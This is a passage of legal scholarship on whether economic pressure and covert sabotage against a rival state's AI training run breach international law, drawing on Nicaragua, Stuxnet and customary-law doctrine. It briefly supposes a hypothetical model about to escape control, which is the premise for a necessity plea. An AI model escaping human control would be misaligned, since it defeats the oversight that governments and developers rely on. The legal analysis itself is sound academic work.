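The regulation's examples of legitimate concerns include international peace and security, human rights and the environment. State A could plausibly present its fear of losing control of AI as a security concern. Preserving its technological lead would be much harder to fit into the list.

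The EU regulation distinguishes economic coercion from unlawful coercion. Coercion becomes unlawful when it tries to make the target do something it has no legal duty to do and reaches a threshold that depends on both the aim and the means. The EU may respond with countermeasures only if the coercion is unlawful. Otherwise, it must keep to its existing obligations.

The regulation is EU law and does not bind State A, but it is useful evidence because the EU includes many of the governments that resist the General Assembly's broader texts. These governments accept that economic coercion can break international law and object mainly to the idea that sanctions in general do.

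### Severity, means and demand

Some lawyers would limit coercion to force, threats of force, support for rebels and any other acts that states specifically agree to include. This definition fits the outcome in *Nicaragua*, but it would make the rule against intervention almost useless against new kinds of pressure. Other scholars offer three broader tests.

One test is how severe the pressure is. The International Law Commission used a strict version in a related rule on states that force others to break the law. The pressure must leave the victim "no effective choice but to comply", and the Commission accepted that serious economic pressure might do this. But if pressure counted only when the victim gave in, a state prepared well enough to resist would lose its legal protection. Caroline Krass raised this objection as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, noting that the same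 act could then be unlawful against one country and lawful against another.

A severity test can avoid that result by measuring the effect the pressure would have on a reasonably prepared state. Governments would still disagree about the threshold. For example, losing 10% of a country's imports might be an inconvenience if the goods are luxury cars but an emergency if they are medicines.

Under another test, pressure is coercive if the harm that State A inflicts or threatens would violate the rights of State B or its nationals. This test is easier to apply, because lawyers can examine the threatened act on its own. But it does not explain *Nicaragua* very well, because the court did not treat the American embargo as intervention even though the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries.

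The lawfulness test may also be too generous to the state applying pressure. In many legal systems, someone who discovers an affair may lawfully tell the deceived spouse, but commits blackmail by demanding money to keep quiet. Combining a lawful act with a demand can therefore be wrongful. In German criminal law, the test is whether the threat is reprehensible in view of its aim, and the EU similarly considers aim and means together.

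The remaining test is whether State A's demand concerns a matter that State B is legally free to decide. Pressing State B to do what international law already requires is therefore not intervention. In 2017, Saudi Arabia and its allies gave Qatar 13 demands, which included closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a Turkish military base, both of which Qatar was free to keep. They also demanded that Qatar stop supporting terrorist organisations, which it was legally obliged to do if the accusation was true.

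The same test covers choices about technology. The first Trump administration pressed allies not to use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their 5G networks. Countries are normally free to choose their own telecoms suppliers, but this did not by itself make the pressure unlawful, because the test does not establish whether the pressure was strong enough to coerce.

A lawful demand doesn't excuse unlawful means. If State A broke a trade agreement to make State B honour a treaty on AI, it would have to justify the trade breach as a countermeasure.

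### Five kinds of pressure on State B

The table covers only non-intervention, in cases where no treaty protects the trade and State B is not yet obliged to accept inspections or stop the run.

| State A's act | Severity | Means | Demand | Result | Fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to sell chips, in order to slow State B | Usually moderate | Lawful | None | Lawful | State A makes supply depend on a change in State B's policy |
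| Refuses until State B accepts safety inspections | Depends on other suppliers | Lawful | State B may refuse | Contested, probably lawful | State B has already agreed to inspections, which would make it clearly lawful |
| Presses third states to refuse as well | Higher for State B, and possibly serious for the third state | Depends on what State A threatens | The third state may refuse | Contested if State A uses threats | State A only asks, which would be lawful |
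| Cuts off computing that State B's public services need | Very high | Possibly lawful | None, or one that State B may refuse | Contested, and probably unlawful if sudden and tied to a demand | State B has enough time to move its services |
| Threatens sabotage unless State B stops its run | High | Unlawful on most views | State B may refuse | Unlawful on most views | State B is already obliged to stop, though the sabotage would still need a justification |

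#### Refusing to sell

State A can decide what its own factories export. Its refusal to sell chips makes State B's project slower and more expensive, but State B can buy elsewhere, build its own or make do with fewer. A hostile motive does not turn the refusal into prohibited intervention. *Nicaragua* strongly supports State A here, since the Court found that the US embargo did not breach the principle of non-intervention, and that embargo covered far more of the two countries' trade than a refusal to sell one product.

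State B's best argument would be that it cannot buy accelerators elsewhere. Suppose it needs 500,000 a year. If State A supplies 100,000 of them and then refuses to sell, State B must replace a fifth of its supply. If State A supplies 450,000 and no one else could replace them for five years, the refusal could end State B's most ambitious projects. On the severity test, the second refusal is closer to coercion. But State A has not asked State B's government to do anything, and legal authorities give little support to a general right to buy from a monopolist.

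#### Refusing until State B accepts inspections

Offering State B the chips on the condition that it accepts inspectors is politically more attractive than a flat refusal, because State B has a way to get them. But the condition also makes State A's position easier to challenge legally, because State A is using the chips to influence a decision that belongs to State B. On the traditional account, this link between harm and demand is the core of coercion.

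State A's history as a supplier also matters. If it has never sold advanced chips to State B, it is offering something new in return for inspections, but if State B has built its industry around State A's chips, the same condition is a threat to take away something State B relies on. State A has not broken a duty to supply in either case. It would also have a stronger case under the EU's criteria because it has a recognised safety concern, proposed talks first and asked only for inspections that address the danger.

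State B could probably refuse State A's demand even if it lost all access to new accelerators, because a government can run a country without the most advanced AI model. State A's case would be weaker if it used the same leverage to demand something unrelated, such as the end of a military alliance.

#### Pressing third states

Suppose State D also makes accelerators and wants to keep selling them to State B. State A may give State D its evidence and ask it to stop, because persuasion isn't coercion.

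If State A instead threatens State D with heavy tariffs, State D may have a better complaint than State B, because State D is entitled to decide its own export policy and State A has tied a specific demand to a specific harm. If State D were an EU member, the threat would come close to meeting the regulation's definition of economic coercion. The threat would be more clearly unlawful if the tariffs broke a trade agreement with State D.

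State B could rely on the 1970 declaration's ban on encouraging others to use coercive economic measures. That argument works only if the refusals coerce State B. If each country may lawfully refuse to sell, it is hard to see why asking them to refuse together would be unlawful, although the combined pressure would be more severe.

The American embargo on Cuba shows how strongly governments object when a sanctioning state interferes with their own trade. UN News' *Amid shifting alliances, General Assembly demands end to US embargo on Cuba* (2025) reports that the Assembly again urged states to reject laws such as the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, which lets Americans sue foreign companies that use property Cuba confiscated. The resolution is not binding, but the objection is relevant to any chip control that punishes a third country's companies for selling to State B.

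#### Cutting off public services

State A might order its cloud companies to stop serving State B altogether. If State B's hospitals, tax office and benefit system run on those companies' computers, the order would slow AI research and also deprive State B's government of systems it needs to carry out its own decisions.

State A would reply that it has only withdrawn its companies' services and has not entered any foreign system. This is a serious argument on the lawfulness test, provided that no treaty or contract-based right requires the service to continue. It is much weaker on the severity test, because a government that can't pay pensions or admit hospital patients may have no realistic choice but to accept State A's demand.

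The length of notice could decide the case. State B could move its records to other suppliers in 18 months but not in two days, and if it had 18 months and didn't move them, that failure would be partly its own responsibility. State A could also block only the company that trains the model and spare public services. If State A knows this and still cuts everyone off, State B can more easily show that State A meant to put pressure on its government. Patients' deaths could also lead to human rights claims, whatever a court decided about intervention.

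If State A makes no demand, the outcome depends on which account of coercion a court accepts. A court would find no coercion if the test is whether State A forced State B to make a choice. But if it is enough that State B lost control of its own affairs, the court could find intervention where State A intended that result.

#### Threatening sabotage

If State A threatens to sabotage a training run unless State B stops it, State A is making a demand about a choice State B is free to make and backing it with harm State A has no right to inflict. State A doesn't have to carry out the threat, or even mean it, as long as State B reasonably believes it, because a convincing bluff can make a government abandon its policy.

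The British position on sovereignty can make the lawfulness test circular. If unauthorised access is not in itself unlawful, State A could argue that the threatened operation is unlawful only if it counts as intervention, which is the question at issue. The other tests avoid this problem. State A has demanded that State B give up a national project and has threatened serious damage if State B refuses.

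A treaty that obliged State B to stop would change the analysis, because State A would then be demanding only that State B comply with the treaty. State A would still have to justify the sabotage itself.

### Does denying technology leave State B free to choose?

A defender of chip controls could object that none of this concerns State B's freedom, because without the chips State B can still adopt any AI policy it likes and only has fewer means of carrying it out. Kurosaki reasons similarly when he applies the British approach to the theft of a model's weights. The theft deprives a state of a strategic asset but does not compel its government to change any decision.

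State B would reply that developing technology is one of the choices the law protects. The *Nicaragua* judgment gives this argument some support, since the International Court of Justice said that every state has a fundamental right "to choose and implement" its own political, economic and social systems. A right to implement a policy would mean little if another state could lawfully wreck every attempt. Supporters of the resolution against unilateral measures also linked such measures to development by choosing the anniversary of the General Assembly's Declaration on the Right to Development as the annual day.

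The reply goes too far if it entitles State B to other countries' products. Other countries need not sell rockets to a country that has chosen to have a space programme. If every refusal that hindered a policy were intervention, the cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota would also have been intervention, since Nicaragua had chosen an economy that depended partly on sugar exports.

The objection also goes too far if it covers destruction, because State A could then destroy every accelerator in State B and still say that State B's government was free to choose its AI policy. The better distinction is between withholding help and taking away what the other state already has. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen mention an operation in the early 1980s in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with secretly altered software, which they say eventually led to a major pipeline disaster.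 If the United States had refused to sell the software, the Soviet Union could have looked for another supplier or written its own. The United States took away that opportunity by supplying software that was meant to fail.

Under this distinction, the objection is a good defence of a plain refusal to sell chips but a poor defence of sabotage, which destroys work that State B's company has already done with chips it was entitled to use. It also does little to defend conditional refusals, because a demand for inspections is aimed directly at State B's policy. Withdrawing cloud services is the hardest case, because the computers belong to State A's companies but the hospital records on them belong to State B.

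## Does official silence after sabotage change the law?

Repeated sabotage probably does not become lawful just because no one admits it or protests against it. Customary law changes when states treat a practice as a matter of right, and a secret operation gives other governments little to accept or reject. Silence matters more where the rule is in doubt, as with sovereignty in cyberspace, because it makes a prohibition harder to prove.

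### When silence counts as acceptance

In 2018 the International Law Commission adopted 16 conclusions on how to tell whether a customary rule exists. They are guidance, not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December in its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2019).

According to the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), a customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief among states that the practice is a matter of law. A lawyer must look for each separately. Rolling out a red carpet for a visiting president is a common practice, but it doesn't create a customary rule because states don't regard it as a legal matter. A legal belief that no practice supports doesn't create one either.

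A state's failure to object can be evidence that it accepts a practice as lawful, but only if it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A state is in a position to react if it knows about the practice, or must have known because the practice was widely publicized, and has had the time and ability to respond. The circumstances usually call for a reaction if the practice harms that state's rights or interests. Even then, the state may have stayed quiet for another reason.

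In the Anglo-Norwegian *Fisheries* case of 1951, a state's silence counted against it. Norway had measured its territorial waters from straight lines between outlying points on its coast, which closed large areas to foreign trawlers. It had published decrees on this system since 1869. Britain, a fishing power with an obvious interest in those waters, made no formal protest for more than 60 years. The International Court of Justice took other states' general toleration of the system as a sign that they did not consider it unlawful.

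Unlike Norway's decrees, State A's sabotage is covert. The Commission does not require a practice to be public, but other states must know about it. According to the United Nations commentary, it is hard to see how confidential conduct could contribute to custom "unless and until it is known to other States". In version 2, nobody outside State A knows about the sabotage while the corruption stays hidden, so other states have no practice to accept. In version 1, everybody can see that 100,000 accelerators have stopped, but they may not know that a government caused it.

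If State A told State B about the sabotage in confidence, only State B would be in a position to react. Its silence could count as evidence of its own view, but one state's view falls far short of general acceptance.

The rule on silence also favours states with good intelligence services. When governments debated the conclusions in 2018, one delegation warned that treating a failure to react as acceptance could burden states that lacked the means to respond. A country that can't trace an intrusion can't protest against whoever carried it out, so it would be unfair to count its silence as consent.

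### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the strongest candidate for a precedent, because the victim learned what had happened and the harm was physical. Security researchers identified the malware in June 2010. Outside analysts estimate that it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, based largely on the number of machines Iran removed. Experts still disagree about how much the attack delayed Iran's nuclear programme.

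The United States and Israel are suspected of creating Stuxnet, but neither has officially admitted it. In December 2010 Gary Samore, the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, avoided a question about Stuxnet but said he was "glad to hear they are having troubles with their centrifuge machines". In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that the two countries had built the malware together and that President Obama had ordered the attacks to continue. The Justice Department then investigated the leak. A retired general, James Cartwright, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with journalists, and Obama pardoned him the following January. None of this amounts to a legal claim, because officials who hint or leak have not asserted that international law entitled their government to act.

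Iran's response to Stuxnet was uneven. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges, which made the damage sound minor. In April 2011 the head of Iran's civil defence organisation blamed the United States and Israel. Iran is not known to have brought an international claim. Corn and Jensen note that no state has called Stuxnet a use of force, though many commentators have. The Tallinn Manual's experts were divided on whether it was grave enough to justify self-defence.

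Iran's silence about Stuxnet before June 2010 isn't evidence of acceptance, because Iran apparently did not know why its machines were failing. After that it knew, and the circumstances plainly called for a reaction, so its later conduct is the best case for inferring a victim's acceptance. Even that case is weak. A state can decline to call an operation a use of force without accepting it as lawful, because the operation could still breach sovereignty or the rule on intervention. Iran also had practical reasons to play down the damage. In 2020 its armed forces published a statement treating unlawful intrusion into another state's computer systems as a possible violation of sovereignty, which is hard to reconcile with Iran having accepted Stuxnet.

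The other standard example, the Soviet pipeline disaster of the early 1980s, is too uncertain to use. Corn and Jensen present it as fact in a piece for the Lieber Institute, but the story of a huge explosion in 1982 comes mainly from a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former American official. A former KGB officer from the region replied that the only explosion there that year was a small one caused by poor construction. An earlier account by Gus Weiss, who helped run the American operation, mentioned defective turbines on a pipeline but no explosion. Even if Reed was right, other governments apparently didn't know about the sabotage for two decades, so their silence during that time proves nothing about the law.

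### Three kinds of silence

The author, the victim and the bystanders are silent for different reasons, and most of those reasons have little to do with law.

| Who is silent | Reasons unrelated to law | What the silence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Author (State A) | Protecting sources and methods, avoiding retaliation, giving the victim room not to respond | Nothing about what State A believes it is entitled to do |
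| Victim (States B and C) | Hiding weakness, concealing how it detected the intrusion, avoiding pressure at home to retaliate, protecting its own similar operations | Acceptance, but only if it knew about the operation and had no better explanation |
| Bystanders (State D and others) | Lack of evidence, loyalty to an ally, approval of the result, trade with the author | Little, unless the operation affected their own rights |

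A saboteur's job often requires secrecy. Kurosaki quotes a former director of GCHQ, who called "stealth and ambiguity" key attributes of cyber operations. American law defines covert action as activity where the government's role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged, so an agency that announced its legal reasons would defeat the purpose.

A victim may also stay quiet because it does the same thing. In 2015 the United States discovered that intruders, whom officials suspected of working for China, had copied the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Kurosaki reports that a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the intrusion "honorable espionage work". That remark is closer to acceptance than silence is, but the speaker had left office and was talking about spying. Under the United Nations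 commentary, only comparable incidents count as practice, and copying files is not comparable to destroying a training run.

In the invented case, State B's company might also stay silent, hiding the corruption from investors, customers and even its government. A company's conduct does not create customary law, so its silence has no legal weight, but it could keep State B from learning enough to protest.

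Two Israeli air strikes show how much an attacker's silence affects whether other states speak out. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, announced the strike and claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack within two weeks. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later found was very likely a reactor. Israel said nothing, and Syria denied that it had been building a reactor. Few governments protested, and the Council passed no resolution.

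The law on bombing reactors did not change between 1981 and 2007, at least not because of anything states said. Israel made no claim about the 2007 attack that other states had to answer, and Syria did not want an investigation. The two situations also differed politically, so Israel's silence does not fully explain why other states were quiet. But anyone who cited their quiet as proof of a new legal permission would have to explain why Israel had not asserted one.

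### What victims did after later operations

Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined 11 cyber operations that took place after the first Tallinn Manual appeared in 2013 and asked whether states had behaved as though its rules were law. They found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules, and states had shown uneven interest in making the law more certain. They thought the growing need to respond jointly to attacks might lead governments to view the rules more favourably.

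One of their cases concerns the flooding of American banks' websites with traffic from 2012 onwards. In March 2016 the Justice Department announced charges against seven Iranians, whom it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The attorney general promised not to let any individual, group or nation "sabotage American financial institutions". The charges, however, were for crimes under American law. An indictment shows that a government objects, but not which international rule, if any, it thinks the other state has broken.

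The response to the Sony hack was similar. In December 2014 the United States blamed North Korea for an attack that had destroyed data at the film studio and exposed employees' private messages. President Obama called the attack "cyber-vandalism" rather than an act of war, and imposed sanctions the following month. North Korea denied responsibility.

More recent victims have said more:

- **Georgia.** In October 2019 a cyberattack defaced thousands of Georgian websites and disrupted television broadcasts. Four months later Georgia, the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments blamed Russian military intelligence. Georgia's foreign ministry said that the attack infringed the country's sovereignty. Russia denied it.
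- **Natanz.** In April 2021 sabotage cut the power at the plant. Iran blamed Israel and wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the attack was "nuclear terrorism" and a grave breach of international law. Whether the attackers used malware, explosives or both is still unclear.
- **Albania.** In September 2022 Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran over a cyberattack that had disrupted its government's online services. Iran denied responsibility. The United States condemned the attack as contrary to norms of responsible state behaviour, which are voluntary standards that governments have agreed at the United Nations.

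These reactions, especially Iran's, weaken any claim that victims have tolerated sabotage. Iran responded cautiously to Stuxnet, but 11 years later it described sabotage at the same plant in legal terms. Governments that were not victims were less clear. When governments appeal to voluntary norms, they condemn an act without saying whether it was unlawful, which leaves them freer to do something similar.

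### Denial and the *Nicaragua* judgment

To prove that international law permits sabotage, a government would have to show more than a series of incidents. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In paragraph 186, which the Commission's commentary quotes, the court said that conduct inconsistent with a rule should generally be treated as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule. It added that when a state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception or justification within the rule, this tends "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the defence is valid.

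In paragraph 207, the court explained that the customary rule might change if a state relied on a new right or a previously unrecognised exception, and other states shared that view in principle. The court found no such claim in the practice it examined. American officials had sometimes explained interventions by pointing to another country's domestic policies, ideology or level of armaments, but the court regarded these explanations as statements of policy, not of law.

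That distinction applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If State A announced that it would disable any bid for dominance in AI, it would be stating a policy about a rival's capabilities, much like the American statements about armaments. To help change the law to permit this, State A would have to say that international law entitles it to act, and other states would have to agree.

Kurosaki applies the *Nicaragua* reasoning to cyber intrusions. He argues that a state leaves a rule's authority intact if it breaks the rule but denies doing so, as China did over the personnel records and Russia did over SolarWinds. The United Nations commentary supports him, saying that breaches are especially unlikely to prevent a general practice from forming if the state denies the violation.

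States have long made such denials. Corn and Jensen cite the destruction of the Black Tom munitions depot in New York harbour in July 1916, when the United States was still neutral, as an example of sabotage in statecraft. Germany denied responsibility for years. In 1939 a German-American claims commission found it responsible, and the awards for Black Tom and a related fire at a munitions plant came to about $50 million. Germany never argued that it had been free to blow up a neutral country's depot, so the case is not an example of a state claiming a right to commit sabotage.

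The *Nicaragua* reasoning has limits. A government that denies an operation may do so only because it fears retaliation, so its denial is weak evidence that it believes in the rule. A refusal to comment is even weaker evidence, because it neither denies a breach nor offers an excuse. State A's silence therefore leaves the rule on intervention unchanged but adds little support for it.

A more serious objection is that paragraph 186 assumes a rule that states already recognise. Non-intervention is such a rule, so a saboteur needs an exception to it. But whether sovereignty forbids intrusions into foreign computers is still disputed, so the saboteur may not need to prove that sovereignty permits the intrusion. On Corn and Jensen's approach, those who assert a prohibition must show state practice and *opinio juris* to support it, which is harder to do each time a victim knows about an intrusion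 and doesn't call it unlawful.

Supporters of the sovereignty rule can answer that it already exists in the physical world and that they are only applying it to computers. The Commission allows some deduction from general rules, but only with caution and as an aid to examining what states do and say. The supporters' argument is reasonable, but the long record of victims who avoided the word "sovereignty" still counts against it. Official silence has probably done more to slow the growth of a prohibition than to create a permission.

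### What denial costs State A

State A can't both keep its operation secret and defend it. If State B had enough evidence to sue, State A's lawyers could try to argue in the alternative that State A did not stop the run and that, if it did, necessity excused it. The necessity argument would fail for lack of proof. State A would have to show what it knew about the model on day 60, which lawful options it had considered and why it rejected them. Only the government that planned the operation would have that evidence, so State A couldn't produce it without contradicting its denial.

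A court might also draw conclusions from the secrecy. Under the United Nations Charter, a state that acts in self-defence must report it to the Security Council immediately. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that the absence of a report may be one factor showing whether the state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence. No such duty applies to necessity, but the reasoning carries over to some extent. A tribunal could question whether a government that told nobody about its sabotage really believed it was preventing a catastrophe.

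State A can fairly reply that intelligence services hide lawful operations as well as unlawful ones, and that admitting the sabotage might have started the conflict it was trying to avoid. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. But Britain admitted that its ships had been in the channel, so the court could judge its conduct without the orders.

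Denial causes a further problem if State B blames the wrong country. Suppose State B freezes State D's assets because it thinks State D stopped the run. State A could prevent the dispute by admitting that it stopped the run itself, but it wants to avoid doing so.

### A later admission

Suppose State A admits the operation two years later, perhaps because a new government takes office or a journalist publishes the orders. Whether it can then justify the sabotage depends on which plea it makes.

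A plea of necessity can still succeed after the delay. Article 25 concerns the peril, the alternatives and the harm at the time of the act, and does not require an announcement. If State A can prove that on day 60 the model was about to escape and nothing else would have stopped it, waiting two years does not weaken the plea in law. The delay does make the plea harder to prove, because witnesses have moved on, the company may have deleted its records, and two years of denials have damaged State A's credibility. Later events could also help or hurt State A's case. For example, the company may have released a model that turned out to be harmless, although a court should judge the danger by the evidence available when State A acted.

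A countermeasure is much harder to justify after the fact, because a later admission can't change the fact that the stoppage put no pressure on the rival to comply while it lasted. If the sabotage were still going on, State A could disclose it and try to meet the conditions for a countermeasure from then on, but the earlier sabotage would remain unlawful.

After State A's admission, years of inaction by State B might also count against State B's claim. Under Article 45 of the ILC Articles, a state can lose the right to bring a claim if it waives the claim or, by its conduct, accepts that the claim has lapsed. State B could hardly have done either before it knew who had injured it. The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to bar claims for delay, however. In 1992 it allowed Nauru to proceed against Australia over phosphate mining that had taken place before Nauru's independence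 in 1968.

### What governments can settle in public

The Commission regards an express public statement that a practice is permitted, prohibited or required as the clearest evidence of *opinio juris*. Statements can also count as practice, so governments can develop the law on sabotage without revealing any operation. But much official thinking remains secret and so can't persuade other governments. Efrony and Shany record that in 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that his government's criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified.

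Published views can change too. In 1999 Pentagon lawyers wrote that an unauthorised electronic intrusion might well violate sovereignty, and might even resemble a physical trespass. Efrony and Shany note that a 2017 Pentagon memorandum was in tension with that approach. Under the Commission's conclusions, such inconsistency may reduce the weight given to a state's practice.

A government can call every intrusion unlawful at the United Nations while its own agencies secretly break into foreign data centres. Until other states learn about the intrusions, only the public statement counts towards forming customary law. This is one reason the strict view of sovereignty can gain support while intrusions continue.

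Kurosaki expects the question to come up in the Global Mechanism, a permanent United Nations forum on the security of information technology that began work in 2026. The United States opposed giving it a separate group on international law. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI was transforming cyber operations within months, but they did not say on what legal basis they would respond if a rival state attacked their AI systems. Austria's 2024 position, announced after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry, is more direct and extends sovereignty to industrial cyber espionage. Kurosaki asks why the same reasoning should not cover the computers that train AI.

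Public positions would be most useful if governments took them before an incident. If State C had already declared that any unauthorised interference with a data centre on its territory violates its sovereignty, its silence on day 60 would be hard to read as consent. It could also protest without naming a culprit, by stating that whichever government stopped the accelerators had broken international law. This would reveal no sources, and State A would have to decide whether to keep quiet, deny involvement or claim a right to act.
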